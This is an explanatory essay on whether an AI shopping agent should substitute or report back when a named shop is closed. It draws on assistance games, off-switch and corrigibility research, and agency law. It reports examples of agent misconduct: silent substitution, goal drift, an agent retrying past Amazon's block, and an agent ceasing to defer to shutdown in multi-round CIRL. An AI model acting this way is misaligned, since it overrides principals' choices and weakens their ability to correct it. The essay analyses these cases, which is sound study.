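# When the Named Shop Is Closed or the Item Is Sold Out: Should an AI Agent Substitute or Report Back?

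## What an agent faces when the named shop or item is unavailable

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a person, such as using websites and apps, filling in forms, making bookings, and ordering and paying for things. People give agents errands much as they would give them to an assistant, by naming an item, a place and a time. If the shop is closed or the item is sold out, the agent can't complete the errand as described and has to do something it wasn't told to do, even if it only stops.

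Suppose a person tells an agent to order a lemon cake for about £30 from Rosa's bakery for a birthday on Saturday at 3 pm. When the agent goes to place the order on Saturday morning, Rosa's is closed until Sunday. A bakery across the road has a lemon cake for £34, and a supermarket has one for £12.

The *principal* is the person for whom the agent acts. The *named target* is the vendor, item or time that the instruction specifies. The birthday errand specifies all three, and the vendor is unavailable on that date. A *substitute* is another vendor, item or time that the agent chooses because the named target is unavailable. The *purpose* is what the principal wanted the named target for. Principals seldom state it because other people usually understand it without being told, and this omission causes much of the difficulty.

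### The possible responses

The obvious option is to change the vendor and keep everything else. The agent orders a lemon cake from across the road, which goes £4 over but arrives by three. It could instead change the time and order from Rosa's for Sunday, which leaves the party without a cake. It could also change the item and bring pastries, though a change of vendor can be a change of item too. The supermarket's £12 cake fits the words "lemon cake", but at well under half the price it may not be the kind of cake the principal had in mind.

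Other responses leave the choice with the principal. The agent can ask, which in practice usually means offering a short list of options, such as a £34 cake from across the road or a £12 one from the supermarket. Or it can stop and *report back*, which means telling the principal that Rosa's is closed and letting them decide what to do. The two are often nearly the same, but an agent that offers only two options has already left out others, such as the principal ringing Rosa at home or skipping the cake.

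The agent can also take a step it can undo. If the bakery across the road will hold a cake until noon without payment, the agent can reserve it and then ask the user, so a slow reply does less damage. But the reservation may not be fully reversible, depending on its terms. If it requires a card number, it may carry a no-show fee, and somebody has to remember to cancel it.

The agent must also decide what to tell the principal. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying how agents behave on everyday tasks, has five categories for an agent that lacks information it needs. The agent may ask and wait; go ahead and ask at the same time; go ahead without asking but flag its assumptions; go ahead and treat its assumptions as fact; or leave out the affected part without explanation. In the birthday errand, an agent that flags its assumptions buys a £34 cake and tells the principal that Rosa's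 was closed. An agent that leaves out the affected part orders the candles and balloons and never mentions the cake.

*Silent substitution* is acting on a substitute without telling the principal that it is one. The principal opens a box, sees a lemon cake and assumes that Rosa made it. An agent can do this without intending to conceal anything. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of phone agents on requests with missing details, distinguishes a "silent guess", where the agent notices an open question and settles it without asking, from a "silent default", where it never notices the question. The paper's example of a silent default is an agent that books a round trip using the app's pre-filled dates. A delivery app that responded to Rosa's closure by filling the basket from the nearest open bakery would create the same risk, and the agents tested ask far too few questions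 to be likely to avoid it.

A closed shop can present an agent with different kinds of problem, which call for different remedies. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks in which agents have to talk to a simulated user, distinguishes three situations in which the agent should consult the user. A goal is underspecified when several paths fit the instruction, as when the user wants to return "the shirt I bought last week" but bought two. It is infeasible when no path fits, for instance because the larger size is out of stock. It requires confirmation when there is one way forward but the user wants a say in it, for instance because the price has gone up.

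Rosa's closure produces all three at once: the order is infeasible as given, the choice between two shops and two days is underspecified once the agent gives up on Rosa's, and the closest match costs £4 more than the principal mentioned. For infeasible goals, Chen and colleagues require the agent to tell the user and then either request a revised goal or propose alternatives. They add that the user's reply may change the task altogether. For example, someone who learns that the medium shirt is unavailable might keep the one they have. In the birthday case, the principal might cancel the order because their sister is baking.

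### Why the principal named Rosa's

Which response is right depends on why the principal said "Rosa's" in the first place, and the instruction fits at least three reasons.

The principal may have named Rosa's only because they walk past it every day or because no other bakery came to mind. In that case, a decent lemon cake from anywhere will do.

Or Rosa's may be the only nearby bakery that keeps nuts out of its kitchen, and one of the guests is allergic. Then the name stands for a requirement the principal never stated, quite possibly because naming Rosa's already met it.

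Rosa may instead be a friend whose business has been slow, and the principal may want her to have the £30. In that case, buying from her is part of the goal, and no cake from another shop would achieve it.

| What the agent does | Rosa's was convenient | Rosa's is nut-free and a guest is allergic | Rosa is a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the £34 cake across the road | Fine, for £4 more | Dangerous, unless that bakery can vouch for its kitchen | Hands the money to her competitor |
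| Buys the £12 supermarket cake | Fine if nobody minds the quality | Possibly the safest cake on offer, if the label rules out nuts | Gives the party a cake and Rosa nothing |
| Orders from Rosa's for Sunday | Useless for the party | Safe, and a day late | Supports Rosa, but leaves the party without a cake |
| Reports back and buys nothing | Returns the errand to someone who wanted rid of it | Lets the principal mention the allergy | Lets the principal decide between Rosa and the party |

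The £34 cake is the closest match on everything an agent can read on a shop's page, namely flavour, price, distance and whether it will be ready by three. An agent that ranks substitutes by their similarity to the named target will therefore pick it. But that cake could put the allergic guest in hospital, and buying it would send the principal's money to the friend's rival. Although the supermarket cake looks like the poorest match, it may be the best choice for that guest because its ingredients are printed on the packet.

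Two items can be equivalent for one purpose but not another. Two game controllers, for example, are not equivalent if only one works with the buyer's console. Ning and colleagues use this mismatch to illustrate how an agent can complete a purchase and still get it wrong.

*Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes a user who wants to exchange an item for a full-size keyboard with clicky keys and an RGB (multicoloured) backlight. The user has said that if RGB is unavailable, they want no backlight. The RGB model is out of stock. An ordinary agent can fail this task by losing track of the condition and choosing a white backlight, which is the wrong choice for this user even though it is more like RGB than no backlight is.

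An agent can sometimes work out for itself why the principal chose Rosa's. Ning and colleagues divide missing details into those an agent can infer from the record of a person's past activity and those only the person can supply. Here, the record may not show which reason applies. A year of weekly orders would establish that the principal likes Rosa's, but convenience, allergy and friendship would explain those orders about equally well. An allergic guest coming for the first time this Saturday would not appear in the record.

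### Unavailable, forbidden, not found yet, temporarily out

All of this assumes that the named target really is *unavailable*, meaning that the vendor cannot supply it by the time the principal needs it. Several other situations look much the same to an agent using a browser.

A target is *forbidden* when someone entitled to refuse the agent has done so. The law may restrict the sale, the principal may have set a spending limit, or the shop may bar automated customers. In TechRadar's *I tried to get ChatGPT Agent (and Gemini) to shop on Amazon*, the writer sent OpenAI's browsing agent to Amazon for pet treats. The agent met a "503 error" page, tried to get round it, met the same page again, and reported that network restrictions had made the task impossible. TechRadar's explanation is that Amazon did not want the agent there.

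That episode shows how misleading an error page can be. By web convention, code 503 means a service is temporarily unavailable, while 403 means a request was refused. An agent that believed the page would conclude that Amazon was down and either keep trying or go elsewhere. If Rosa's website blocked agents in the same way, the shop might be open and have a lemon cake, which the principal could order by phone in a minute. An agent that kept trying to get in would also be working around a refusal while believing it was dealing with a fault.

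*Not found yet* means that the search failed but the item is still available. For example, the agent looks for "lemon cake" on Rosa's menu and finds nothing because Rosa lists it as "torta al limone", or it relies on a map entry with last winter's opening hours. The remedy is to look again or ring the shop, not to substitute.

*Temporarily out* means that the target will be available again, and whether the agent should wait depends on the deadline. If Rosa's has sold its morning batch and the next comes out of the oven at noon, the agent should wait. If Rosa's is closed until Sunday, the agent should treat it as unavailable, because this errand has to be done by 3 pm on Saturday. Had the principal wanted the cake "some time this weekend", the Sunday reopening could have been soon enough.

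Merchants can make these distinctions easier. PayPal's developer documentation has separate message patterns for a shop that is closed for maintenance and a shop that is not allowed to ship to a given country. The maintenance message includes a request to try again later and a field for when the work ends. The shipping message gives regulatory compliance as the reason, lists the countries the merchant does supply, and refers the customer to support. An agent that recorded only "purchase failed" would lose the information it needed. Small bakeries probably won't send structured error messages any time soon.

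### Goal drift and the four views

A request can also serve several purposes, each leading to a broader one. The principal wanted Rosa's cake because they wanted a lemon cake, the lemon cake to hold candles, and the candles to give somebody a happy birthday. The broader the purpose, the more things count as substitutes. An agent that considers only the wish for a lemon cake buys the cake across the road, while one that considers the happy birthday might notice that Rosa's opens on Sunday and write to the guests to move the party.

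*Goal drift* occurs when an agent pursues a different goal from the one its principal set, without the principal having decided on the change. It differs from silent substitution. The agent that moves the party has drifted even if it tells everyone, including the principal. If the principal only wanted a lemon cake by three, an agent that buys the £34 cake without mentioning the change has still kept to the goal.

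People who run errands for others face the same problem, and some legal codes address it. Section 665 of the German Civil Code, translated in *Title 12. Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another*, lets someone acting for another person deviate from instructions if they may assume that the other person would approve if they knew the facts. They must first give notice and wait for a decision, unless delay would be dangerous. Article 397 of the Swiss Code of Obligations, translated in droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act of 30 March 1911* (1911), allows a deviation only if circumstances prevent them from obtaining permission and they may safely assume that it would have been given. Under either rule, a human assistant who could reach the principal by phone would have little room to buy a substitute from another shop without asking.

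There are four main views on what an AI agent should do. One is that it should substitute, because the principal delegated the errand in order to get a birthday cake without further trouble, and buying the £34 cake achieves that.

Another view is that the agent should report back, because the principal should choose the new target and may have had a reason for naming Rosa's that the agent doesn't know. This view draws on the idea of a *corrigible* agent, which tends to act so that its principal can still notice and correct its mistakes. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) go further, proposing that an AI model's overriding objective should be to empower its designated principals to guide, correct and control it.

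A view between these is that the agent should choose between substituting and asking by considering the substitute's *acceptance probability* (the agent's estimate of the chance that the principal would approve it), how bad a wrong cake would be, and how disruptive an interruption would be. The remaining view is that the principal and agent should agree beforehand on *substitution instructions*, directions on which substitutes, if any, the agent may choose. The delivery service Shipt, for example, has customers pick "contact me", "choose for me" or "do not substitute" at checkout.

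## The view that the agent should substitute

On this view, an instruction describes one way of achieving a purpose, and an agent that buys the £34 cake across the road departs from the wording to achieve that purpose. The view allows the agent to tell the principal about the change.

### What people leave out of instructions

Listeners routinely act on something other than the literal words. The entry *Paul Grice* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who hears "Could you close the door?" and closes it instead of answering "yes."

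The philosopher Grice first explained how this works in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He proposed that people in a conversation expect one another to contribute whatever its accepted purpose requires at that point. He called this the Cooperative Principle and broke it down into maxims, which include giving as much information as the exchange needs and no more, and being relevant. In one of his examples, a driver says they are out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open, but the reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought it was shut, so the driver can assume the passer-by thinks it may be open. Grice called such an unstated message an implicature.

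He thought the same expectations governed practical help. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, not two or six. Someone baking a cake who needs sugar doesn't expect salt. These expectations get stronger once the helper has joined in, and the helper shouldn't wander off halfway through.

The maxims explain why the principal gave no fallbacks for the birthday errand. They could have said "from Rosa's, or across the road if Rosa's is closed, or orange if there's no lemon, but not if it costs more than £40". Few people give a competent helper such detailed instructions, because most of the detail would usually be unnecessary. So the principal's silence about other bakeries is only weak evidence that they would object to one. The maxims also give some reason to think that the principal named Rosa's only for convenience. If they had chosen it for its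 nut-free kitchen, a cooperative speaker would probably have mentioned the allergy, since a helper who doesn't know about it could do serious harm.

The same reasoning can also count against substitution. A principal who would accept any bakery could have said "a bakery", so perhaps they named Rosa's because it matters. A defender of substitution can reply that naming a shop saves the helper from choosing one, which is reason enough to name it. Grice doesn't settle this. He had doubts about the maxim against saying too much, and he held that when several explanations would make a remark cooperative, what the speaker implied may be indeterminate between them. That seems right about "from Rosa's". 80,000 Hours, in its notes to a podcast interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, describes the same difficulty for AI systems, which have to guess whether a person considered an option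 and rejected it or never thought of it. Here, the principal may have rejected the bakery across the road or never thought of it.

Grice also observed that speakers can cancel an implicature. A principal who asks for something from Rosa's can rule out every other shop by adding "or not at all". This supports one of the better arguments for substituting. Most principals have ordinary requirements, so it is less work for the few with an unusual one to state it than for everyone to list fallbacks. But the argument only works if principals know that the agent will substitute unless told otherwise, because someone who expects it to stop has no reason to add those words.

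### The cost of stopping at every closed door

An agent that stops whenever an item is missing will often interrupt the principal. Suppose a shopping list has ten items, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being in stock, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are in stock is about 35 per cent, so the agent would have at least one question on roughly two trips in three. The principal would often have to make shopping decisions by text message.

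Stopping to report back can also take the choice away from the principal, because the alternatives may be gone before they reply. If the agent reports at ten on Saturday morning that Rosa's is closed, and the principal is driving until half past two, the other bakery may have sold its last lemon cake by the time they read the message.

### The assistance game

Computer scientists have developed a formal version of the argument from purpose. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines what is now usually called an *assistance game* between a human and a robot. Russell, a co-author, made the idea central to his book *Human Compatible* (2019). His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the book's three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those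 preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

In the game, a hidden quantity, written θ (theta), describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, but both players know how likely each value was at the outset. In each round both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the state, their actions and θ. The robot has no interests of its own, so it can only do well by working out what the human wants and providing it.

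Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples whenever θ is below one third, and the robot knows this. When the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and one third, with an average of one sixth. Since it will learn nothing more before it acts, its best policy is to act as though θ were one sixth. Then 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so it makes 90 staples.

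Like the two staples, an instruction is something the human did, and the agent uses it to update its estimate of what the human wants. In an interview reported in Conn's *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (2016), Russell says that what people ask for is "evidence for what we really want, but it's not ground truth". When Rosa's is closed, the instruction is still evidence that the principal wanted a lemon cake, at around £30, by three. The agent takes the available action with the highest expected reward, and if it can't get any more information, that may well be buying the cake across the road.

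The theory also limits what the agent should change. In his slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2019) takes "fetch some coffee" to mean that, other things being equal, coffee is worth more to the person than the robot would otherwise have expected. The robot doesn't need to know the person's other preferences as long as it leaves everything else unchanged, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. By this reasoning, the agent may change the bakery but should be very reluctant to move the party to Sunday, because the guests have made plans that the agent knows almost nothing about.

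The human in the game can also adapt to the robot. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, for a total of 46.92, and to one of each by making a mixed batch, for a total of 51.00. So a human who understands the robot gives up a little now to send a clearer message. Likewise, a principal who understood the agent would mention the allergy, or say "only Rosa's", when it mattered.

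This supports Grice's picture but has the same weakness. The best pair of strategies in the game depends on the human and robot being able to agree on them in advance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that programming both players to follow such a plan is infeasible in reality. People who ask for a cake haven't agreed with their agent on what leaving out "only" means.

### Why the same agent sometimes asks

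Under this theory, an agent built this way should act on its best guess only when no better information is available. If the principal can answer a question, the agent can often do better by asking.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows why. In the paper, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human what it proposes to do and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The paper first assumes that the human is rational, meaning that they allow the action only if it does them no harm. Waiting is then never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because the human will allow a good action and stop a bad one.

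To illustrate with invented numbers for the birthday errand, suppose that buying no cake scores 0 and that the agent believes the following about the £34 cake.

| Why the principal named Rosa's | Agent's belief | Value of the £34 cake |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa's was convenient | 70% | +10 |
| Rosa is a friend | 25% | −4 |
| Rosa's is nut-free and a guest is allergic | 5% | −100 |

The cake's expected value is 7 − 1 − 5 = 1, so the agent should buy it if the principal's phone is off, though the expected gain is small. If the principal can answer, they will approve the cake in the convenience case and refuse it in the others, which avoids the losses. Asking first therefore has an expected value of 7, which is 6 more than buying without asking.

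Buying the cake with the phone off carries a one in twenty chance of harming a guest, which many people would think reckless. They can express that judgment within the theory by assigning the allergy case a lower value. If that value is below −120, the agent should not buy the cake. The theory provides a way to combine such values but doesn't supply them, and whether an agent could estimate them for a real principal is a separate question.

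Russell's own example of a good robot also asks. In Conn's interview he imagines King Midas, who in the myth wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, giving that order to a machine. Before doing anything, the robot Russell would want asks whether Midas means to include his food, drink and relatives, and then suggests as a substitute that things turn to gold only when he points at them and says a magic word.

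### The objection from the game's assumptions

*CIRL* is short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name of the assistance game. The forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that the agent's willingness to defer depends on three assumptions: the game lasts for one round, the human is rational, and giving feedback has no downside. Relaxing any one of them may lead the agent to stop deferring.

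With more rounds, the agent has a reason to keep playing after a refusal. The post's example has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The agent proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut off. In a single round it would comply, but with 99 rounds left it does better to stay on, do nothing that round, and propose the other action in the next. Similarly, if a principal says no to the £34 cake, meaning "forget the cake", a shopping agent could come back with a supermarket cake, then a cupcake shop. The post's remedy is to give the human a third reply, "wait", so that they can turn down one proposal without ending the errand and keep the shut-off for when they want the agent to stop. A principal can make this distinction in an ordinary text message, provided the agent reads it correctly.

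The case for waiting gets stronger as the agent's uncertainty grows and weaker as the human's replies become less reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. In the birthday errand, suppose the agent knows every guest and has ruled out an allergy, leaving a 75 per cent chance that the principal's reason was convenience and a 25 per cent chance that it was friendship. Buying is now worth 6.5, and asking a principal who never errs is worth 7.5. If the principal gives the wrong answer more than about 12 per cent of the time, perhaps because they skim messages while driving, the agent does better not to ask. In a related result, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is only partly rational, the robot will leave the off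 switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences.

Questions also take up the principal's time and attention. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a hypothetical household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would hardly ever do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless. An agent that takes the burden of questions into account will sometimes act without asking even though it isn't certain. In the allergy-free example, asking gains only 1 point, so it isn't worthwhile if interrupting the principal subtracts 2 points.

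Much of this fails as an objection to substituting. The post makes a good case that a proof of safe behaviour doesn't hold in realistic conditions. But if principals make mistakes and dislike interruptions, an agent running errands has reason to ask less often and substitute more. The post also finds that agents that break the strict rule tend to pause or wait for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the action the human has just refused. A contributor to the post argues in its comments that an assistant that asks only when it is unsure is preferable to one that asks about everything, as long as its uncertainty is *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

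*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve the game and relaxes the assumption that the human is rational. The method still assumes that the human knows exactly what they want, but someone choosing a cake doesn't always know.

A commenter on the post raises a more serious problem. The commenter argues that irrational humans do little harm to the theory if the robot knows how they are irrational, but that trouble arises when the robot has the wrong model of the human or when its initial beliefs leave out what the human actually wants. For example, if an AI is convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream and they beg for chocolate, it may conclude that they are biased against admitting their plain tastes. This worry about whether a principal can still correct the agent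 is central to the case for reporting back.

This can easily happen in the birthday errand. An agent that has ruled out an allergy puts convenience at 75 per cent and friendship at 25 per cent. An agent that never thought of allergies could hold the same beliefs with the same confidence. If asking loses 2 points, both buy the cake without asking. An agent that considered a 5 per cent chance of an allergy would have gained 6 points from asking, so it would have asked. An agent may therefore see no reason to ask when it most needs to, and more careful arithmetic won't help.

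Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers can't solve this problem simply by making agents doubt everything. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, and an underconfident one is ineffective. Adding doubt does more harm when the robot has more options, as a shopping agent does in a city with many bakeries.

These results are about an ideal agent. A shopping agent built on a language model doesn't normally keep a table of beliefs about θ and calculate averages from it, and the commenter thinks it would be really hard to use deep learning, the method behind such models, to build a system that used this kind of formalism as it ran. The assistance game gives a reason why a good helper would substitute in some cases and ask in others, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular product will tell those cases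 apart.

### When a named charity no longer exists

Courts have long dealt with a similar problem in wills. Under the *cy-près* doctrine (from the Law French for "as near as possible"), a court can redirect a charitable gift when the donor's original plan has become impossible. In the typical case described by the law firm Nelsons in *Application Of The Cy-Pres Doctrine To Alter A Charity's Objects*, someone leaves money to a charity that no longer exists by the time they die. The court may give the money to a similar charity if it finds that the person had a *general charitable intention*, meaning a wish to support the cause beyond the institution or method they named. Alexi's *What is the testator's general intention of giving a gift cy près* quotes a judge who asked whether the method was so essential that the charitable intention couldn't be separated from it. His case concerned a soup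 kitchen and cottage hospital for which no land could lawfully be found. In England and Wales, under section 67 of the *Charities Act 2011*, the court or the Charity Commission, which regulates charities, decides the new arrangement. They must consider the spirit of the original gift, the desirability of staying close to its purposes, and whether the charity that will use the money has suitable and effective purposes today.

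This supports the idea that a purpose can outlast the means someone chose for it, and that doing nothing isn't always the faithful response. Section 61, in the Act's part on *Cy-près powers and assistance and supervision of charities by court and Commission* (2013), obliges trustees to take steps towards a new use for the money when the case requires it. The judge's test also fits the birthday errand well, because if Rosa is a friend, the wish to buy a cake can't be separated from the wish to buy it from her. But the doctrine gives little support to an agent that chooses a substitute on its own authority. Under section 67 the court or the Commission approves the change, and when the gift was made by will, they have to work out the wishes of a donor who is dead. The agent's principal is alive and has a phone, so the agent can ask for approval by text message.

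## The view that the agent should report back

People who hold this view treat the named target as a limit on what the agent may do. If the principal asks the agent to order a lemon cake from Rosa's and the shop is closed, the principal hasn't yet decided to buy a cake from anyone else. The principal should make that decision, because it's their money and their party, and a friend may be involved.

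An agent that follows this view can still ring Rosa's in case the website is out of date, find out what other shops have, and ask one of them to hold a cake. But it doesn't buy anything until the principal has replied.

Reporting back also helps when the agent hasn't thought of the principal's real reason for choosing a shop. An agent that reports every closed shop doesn't have to guess that an allergy might matter. A parent who chose Rosa's for its nut-free kitchen will probably remember why when told that the shop is closed.

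### What a corrigible agent does with an errand

Max Harms, who co-wrote *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, has given the most detailed account of how such an agent would behave. He describes a corrigible agent as one that treats itself as a flawed tool and focuses on giving its principal the power to fix its flaws and mistakes. He admits this definition is vague, and in 2024 he made it more concrete with short stories about an agent called Cora and her principal, Prince.

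In one of them, Cora finds a candle burning in an empty room. Prince can relight it if she blows it out, but he can't recover the wax that burns if she leaves it. She blows it out and tells him, in case he had an urgent reason to keep it lit. In another, Prince tells her to draw cats. The drawings themselves don't add to his power to correct her, but she obeys because his instructions are a large part of that power, and ignoring even one would weaken it.

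The story closest to the birthday errand is "Rigidity". Prince sends Cora to the shop for bread. There she overhears two people who know him say he can't tolerate gluten. She wonders whether he meant gluten-free bread and has no way to check. The shop has a reasonable returns policy, so she buys ordinary bread. Harms explains that satisfying Prince's preferences isn't really her job, and that if the bread is a mistake, Prince can easily correct it.

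None of Harms's stories is about a sold-out item or a closed shop, so applying them to Rosa's requires an inference. Cora has fairly good evidence that another loaf would suit Prince better, but she still doesn't change his order. An agent that finds Rosa's closed usually has weaker evidence about why the principal chose the shop, so if Cora shouldn't change the loaf, the agent presumably shouldn't change the bakery.

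The inference has two gaps. Cora could still carry out the order as given because the ordinary bread was on the shelf, but the agent can't order from Rosa's for Saturday at all. Cora could also rely on Prince being able to return the bread, but a birthday cake can't be returned once it's eaten. Another story suggests what Cora would do if the shelf were empty. A journalist corners her with questions about Prince while she is on her way to buy bread. She commits to as little as she can and hurries home to tell him, because giving him a chance to correct her matters more than buying the bread.

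Harms lists "Rigidity" among the downsides of corrigibility. A considerate friend would have bought the gluten-free loaf, but Cora may buy bread that Prince can't eat, leaving him to go back to the shop. Harms accepts some bad service of this kind in return for an agent that its principal can predict.

In his story "Straightforwardness", Prince tells Cora to do the laundry, and she realises that she could send it to a cheap laundry service and earn more than it costs in the time saved. Prince isn't available to discuss it, so she washes the clothes in the normal way and can raise the idea later. Complex plans are more likely to have consequences that Prince didn't foresee. By the same reasoning, an agent shouldn't rearrange an errand just because it has found a more efficient way to do it.

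Harms uses a second agent, Ink, as a counter-example. In "Top-Level-Goal Focus", Prince asks Ink to make a video game. Ink knows that he really wants money and points out a more efficient way to get it. Prince thanks her, but Harms still classes her behaviour as not corrigible. This is surprisingly strict, since Ink has only made a suggestion.

That strictness is a problem for reporting back, because a useful report also makes suggestions. Harms allows some suggestions. When Cora discovers that a factory she built for Prince is accumulating toxic waste, she tells him about the problem, the options and their likely consequences, and leaves the decision to him. The difference seems to be that Cora's options deal with an obstacle in the task Prince set, while Ink goes beyond the task to a broader purpose. Mentioning the £34 cake in a report is therefore like what Cora does, while telling the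 principal that a magician would please the guests more than any cake is like what Ink does.

The view also doesn't require the agent to ask questions constantly. Harms gives another counter-example in which Ink questions Prince in detail before every cat drawing. When he leaves the room and tells her to stay and keep working, she follows him to make sure he is still involved, putting the habit of consulting him above his instruction.

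### The gamble that a corrigible agent declines

Harms distinguishes corrigibility from satisfying the principal's preferences, which is roughly what the robot in an assistance game tries to do. In his example, an AI agent can attempt something worth 100 to the principal, such as making a superior copy of itself, but the attempt has a 40 per cent chance of going irreversibly wrong and leaving the principal with −100 instead. The opportunity won't last, the agent can't reach the principal, and its only alternative is to do nothing.

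The expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. An agent that aims to satisfy preferences could reasonably go ahead, but a corrigible agent declines unless the principal had already ordered the action and confirmed that they understood the risk. Harms suspects that a well-designed corrigible agent wouldn't do the calculation at all, because it doesn't have permission to take the action.

If 100 and −100 fully measure how much the outcomes matter to the principal, including any dislike of risk, then declining gives up an expected gain of 20. The case for declining therefore has to rest on doubt about the agent's figures. If the true chance of disaster is 50 per cent rather than 40, the expected gain is zero, and if it's higher, the expected result is a loss. An agent that thinks its judgment may be faulty has a reason not to take an irreversible action that depends on its estimate being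 right.

Buying the £34 cake leaves less room for error than the gamble in Harms's example. On the earlier invented figures, with a 5 per cent chance of an allergy valued at −100, buying it was worth only 1. Each percentage point of probability that moves from "Rosa's was convenient" to "a guest is allergic" lowers that value by 1.1, so it reaches zero at about 5.9 per cent. An error of one percentage point is therefore enough to make the purchase not worthwhile, whereas the agent in Harms's example can be wrong by ten. The shopping agent also has to estimate the chance of an allergy that the principal's messages may never have mentioned.

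But the argument is much weaker if the agent has good reason to rule out an allergy. Then the worst outcome is that the principal has spent £34 they would rather have kept or given to Rosa. That's annoying, but it doesn't reduce anyone's ability to correct the agent next time. Harms himself thinks that a corrigible agent needn't be cautious when a failure can be fixed, and that its caution should grow with the stakes.

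Doing nothing is also less safe on Saturday than in the example, where it leaves everything as it was. If the agent does nothing, there will be no cake at three o'clock, and nobody can fix that afterwards. Cora, in the candle story, likewise acted when leaving things alone was the irreversible option. So if the principal is driving until half past two and can't answer, Harms's own reasoning favours a step that keeps both possibilities open, such as a free reservation or a cancellable order, and doesn't clearly favour waiting.

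Harms also argues from what happens when training goes slightly wrong. He expects an agent that is only partly helpful to defend the parts of itself that differ from what its principal wants, but he thinks an agent that is only partly corrigible is at least somewhat likely to remain easy to shut down. This argument is about AI systems powerful enough to resist their developers. Harms calls household chores an extremely reckless use for such a system and says he chose the setting to engage readers' intuitions. The argument has little bearing on whether a shopping app should buy a cake, unless small substitutions can build up into a change of goal, and his stories provide no evidence on whether they can.

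His doubts about preferences apply more directly. He isn't sure that people have coherent preferences for an agent to discover, and he is wary of an agent that fills in the gaps for them. A principal who likes Rosa and also wants a cake by three may never have considered which matters more, so the agent has no answer to infer. The principal forms a preference when they hear that they can't have both, and an agent that buys the £34 cake before telling them has made the choice for them. In a reply to a reader, Harms goes further and says that even an agent that knows what its principal wants deep down shouldn't pursue it unless told to. But few people would want an assistant to hold back when the assistant knew for certain that any lemon cake would do.

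### How far an agent's authority extends in law

Courts have had to decide what happens when a human agent goes beyond their instructions. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the rules that US courts apply, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. An AI program isn't a person and may not be able to agree to anything, so these rules apply to it only by analogy, but they show what people have thought fair to expect of someone running an errand.

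The *Restatement* requires an agent to act only within the scope of their actual authority and to comply with the principal's lawful instructions. Both duties favour reporting back, as does the principal's control over the agent. Unlike a trustee, who decides what is best for somebody else, an agent carries out the wishes of someone who can change the instructions at any time.

Much then depends on what "actual authority" covers, which is more than the word "limit" suggests. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) defines it to include what the principal said or implied, and acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The test is how the agent reasonably understands the principal's words and objectives when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal meant by something, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent should interpret it as a reasonable person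 in the same position would, given the context.

In the casebook's example, a driver who has to take a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, although nobody mentioned petrol, because the trip requires it. Similarly, someone who agrees to auction a man's painted figurines may accept bids for them.

Paying Rosa's delivery charge would be incidental in this sense. Buying from another bakery is harder to classify. The agent may have authority to buy the £34 cake if a reasonable person would take the principal's objective to be a lemon cake by three, with Rosa's merely one place to get it, but not if they would take "from Rosa's" to be part of the objective. The law therefore doesn't treat every named shop as a strict limit. The agent's authority depends on the principal's purpose, which is also the issue that divides the other views.

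Open Casebook also shows how an agent can exceed its authority by accepting the small print. In its example, the same man sends an agent to buy first-edition gaming books. The seller turns out to be the man's childhood bully, who has slipped in a clause sending any claim about the bullying to private arbitration instead of court. The agent has authority to buy the books but not to accept that clause. A shopping agent that changes vendor will often meet new terms, and the principal can't have considered those terms when naming Rosa's.

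Authority can also shrink during an errand. According to the American Law Institute, it ends when new circumstances should lead the agent to reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action. If the agent learns on Saturday morning that the party has been cancelled, it should no longer order the cake, even if Rosa's is open. Rosa's closure could also end the agent's authority to make related purchases. If the principal had also asked for candles to match Rosa's icing, the agent should check before buying them.

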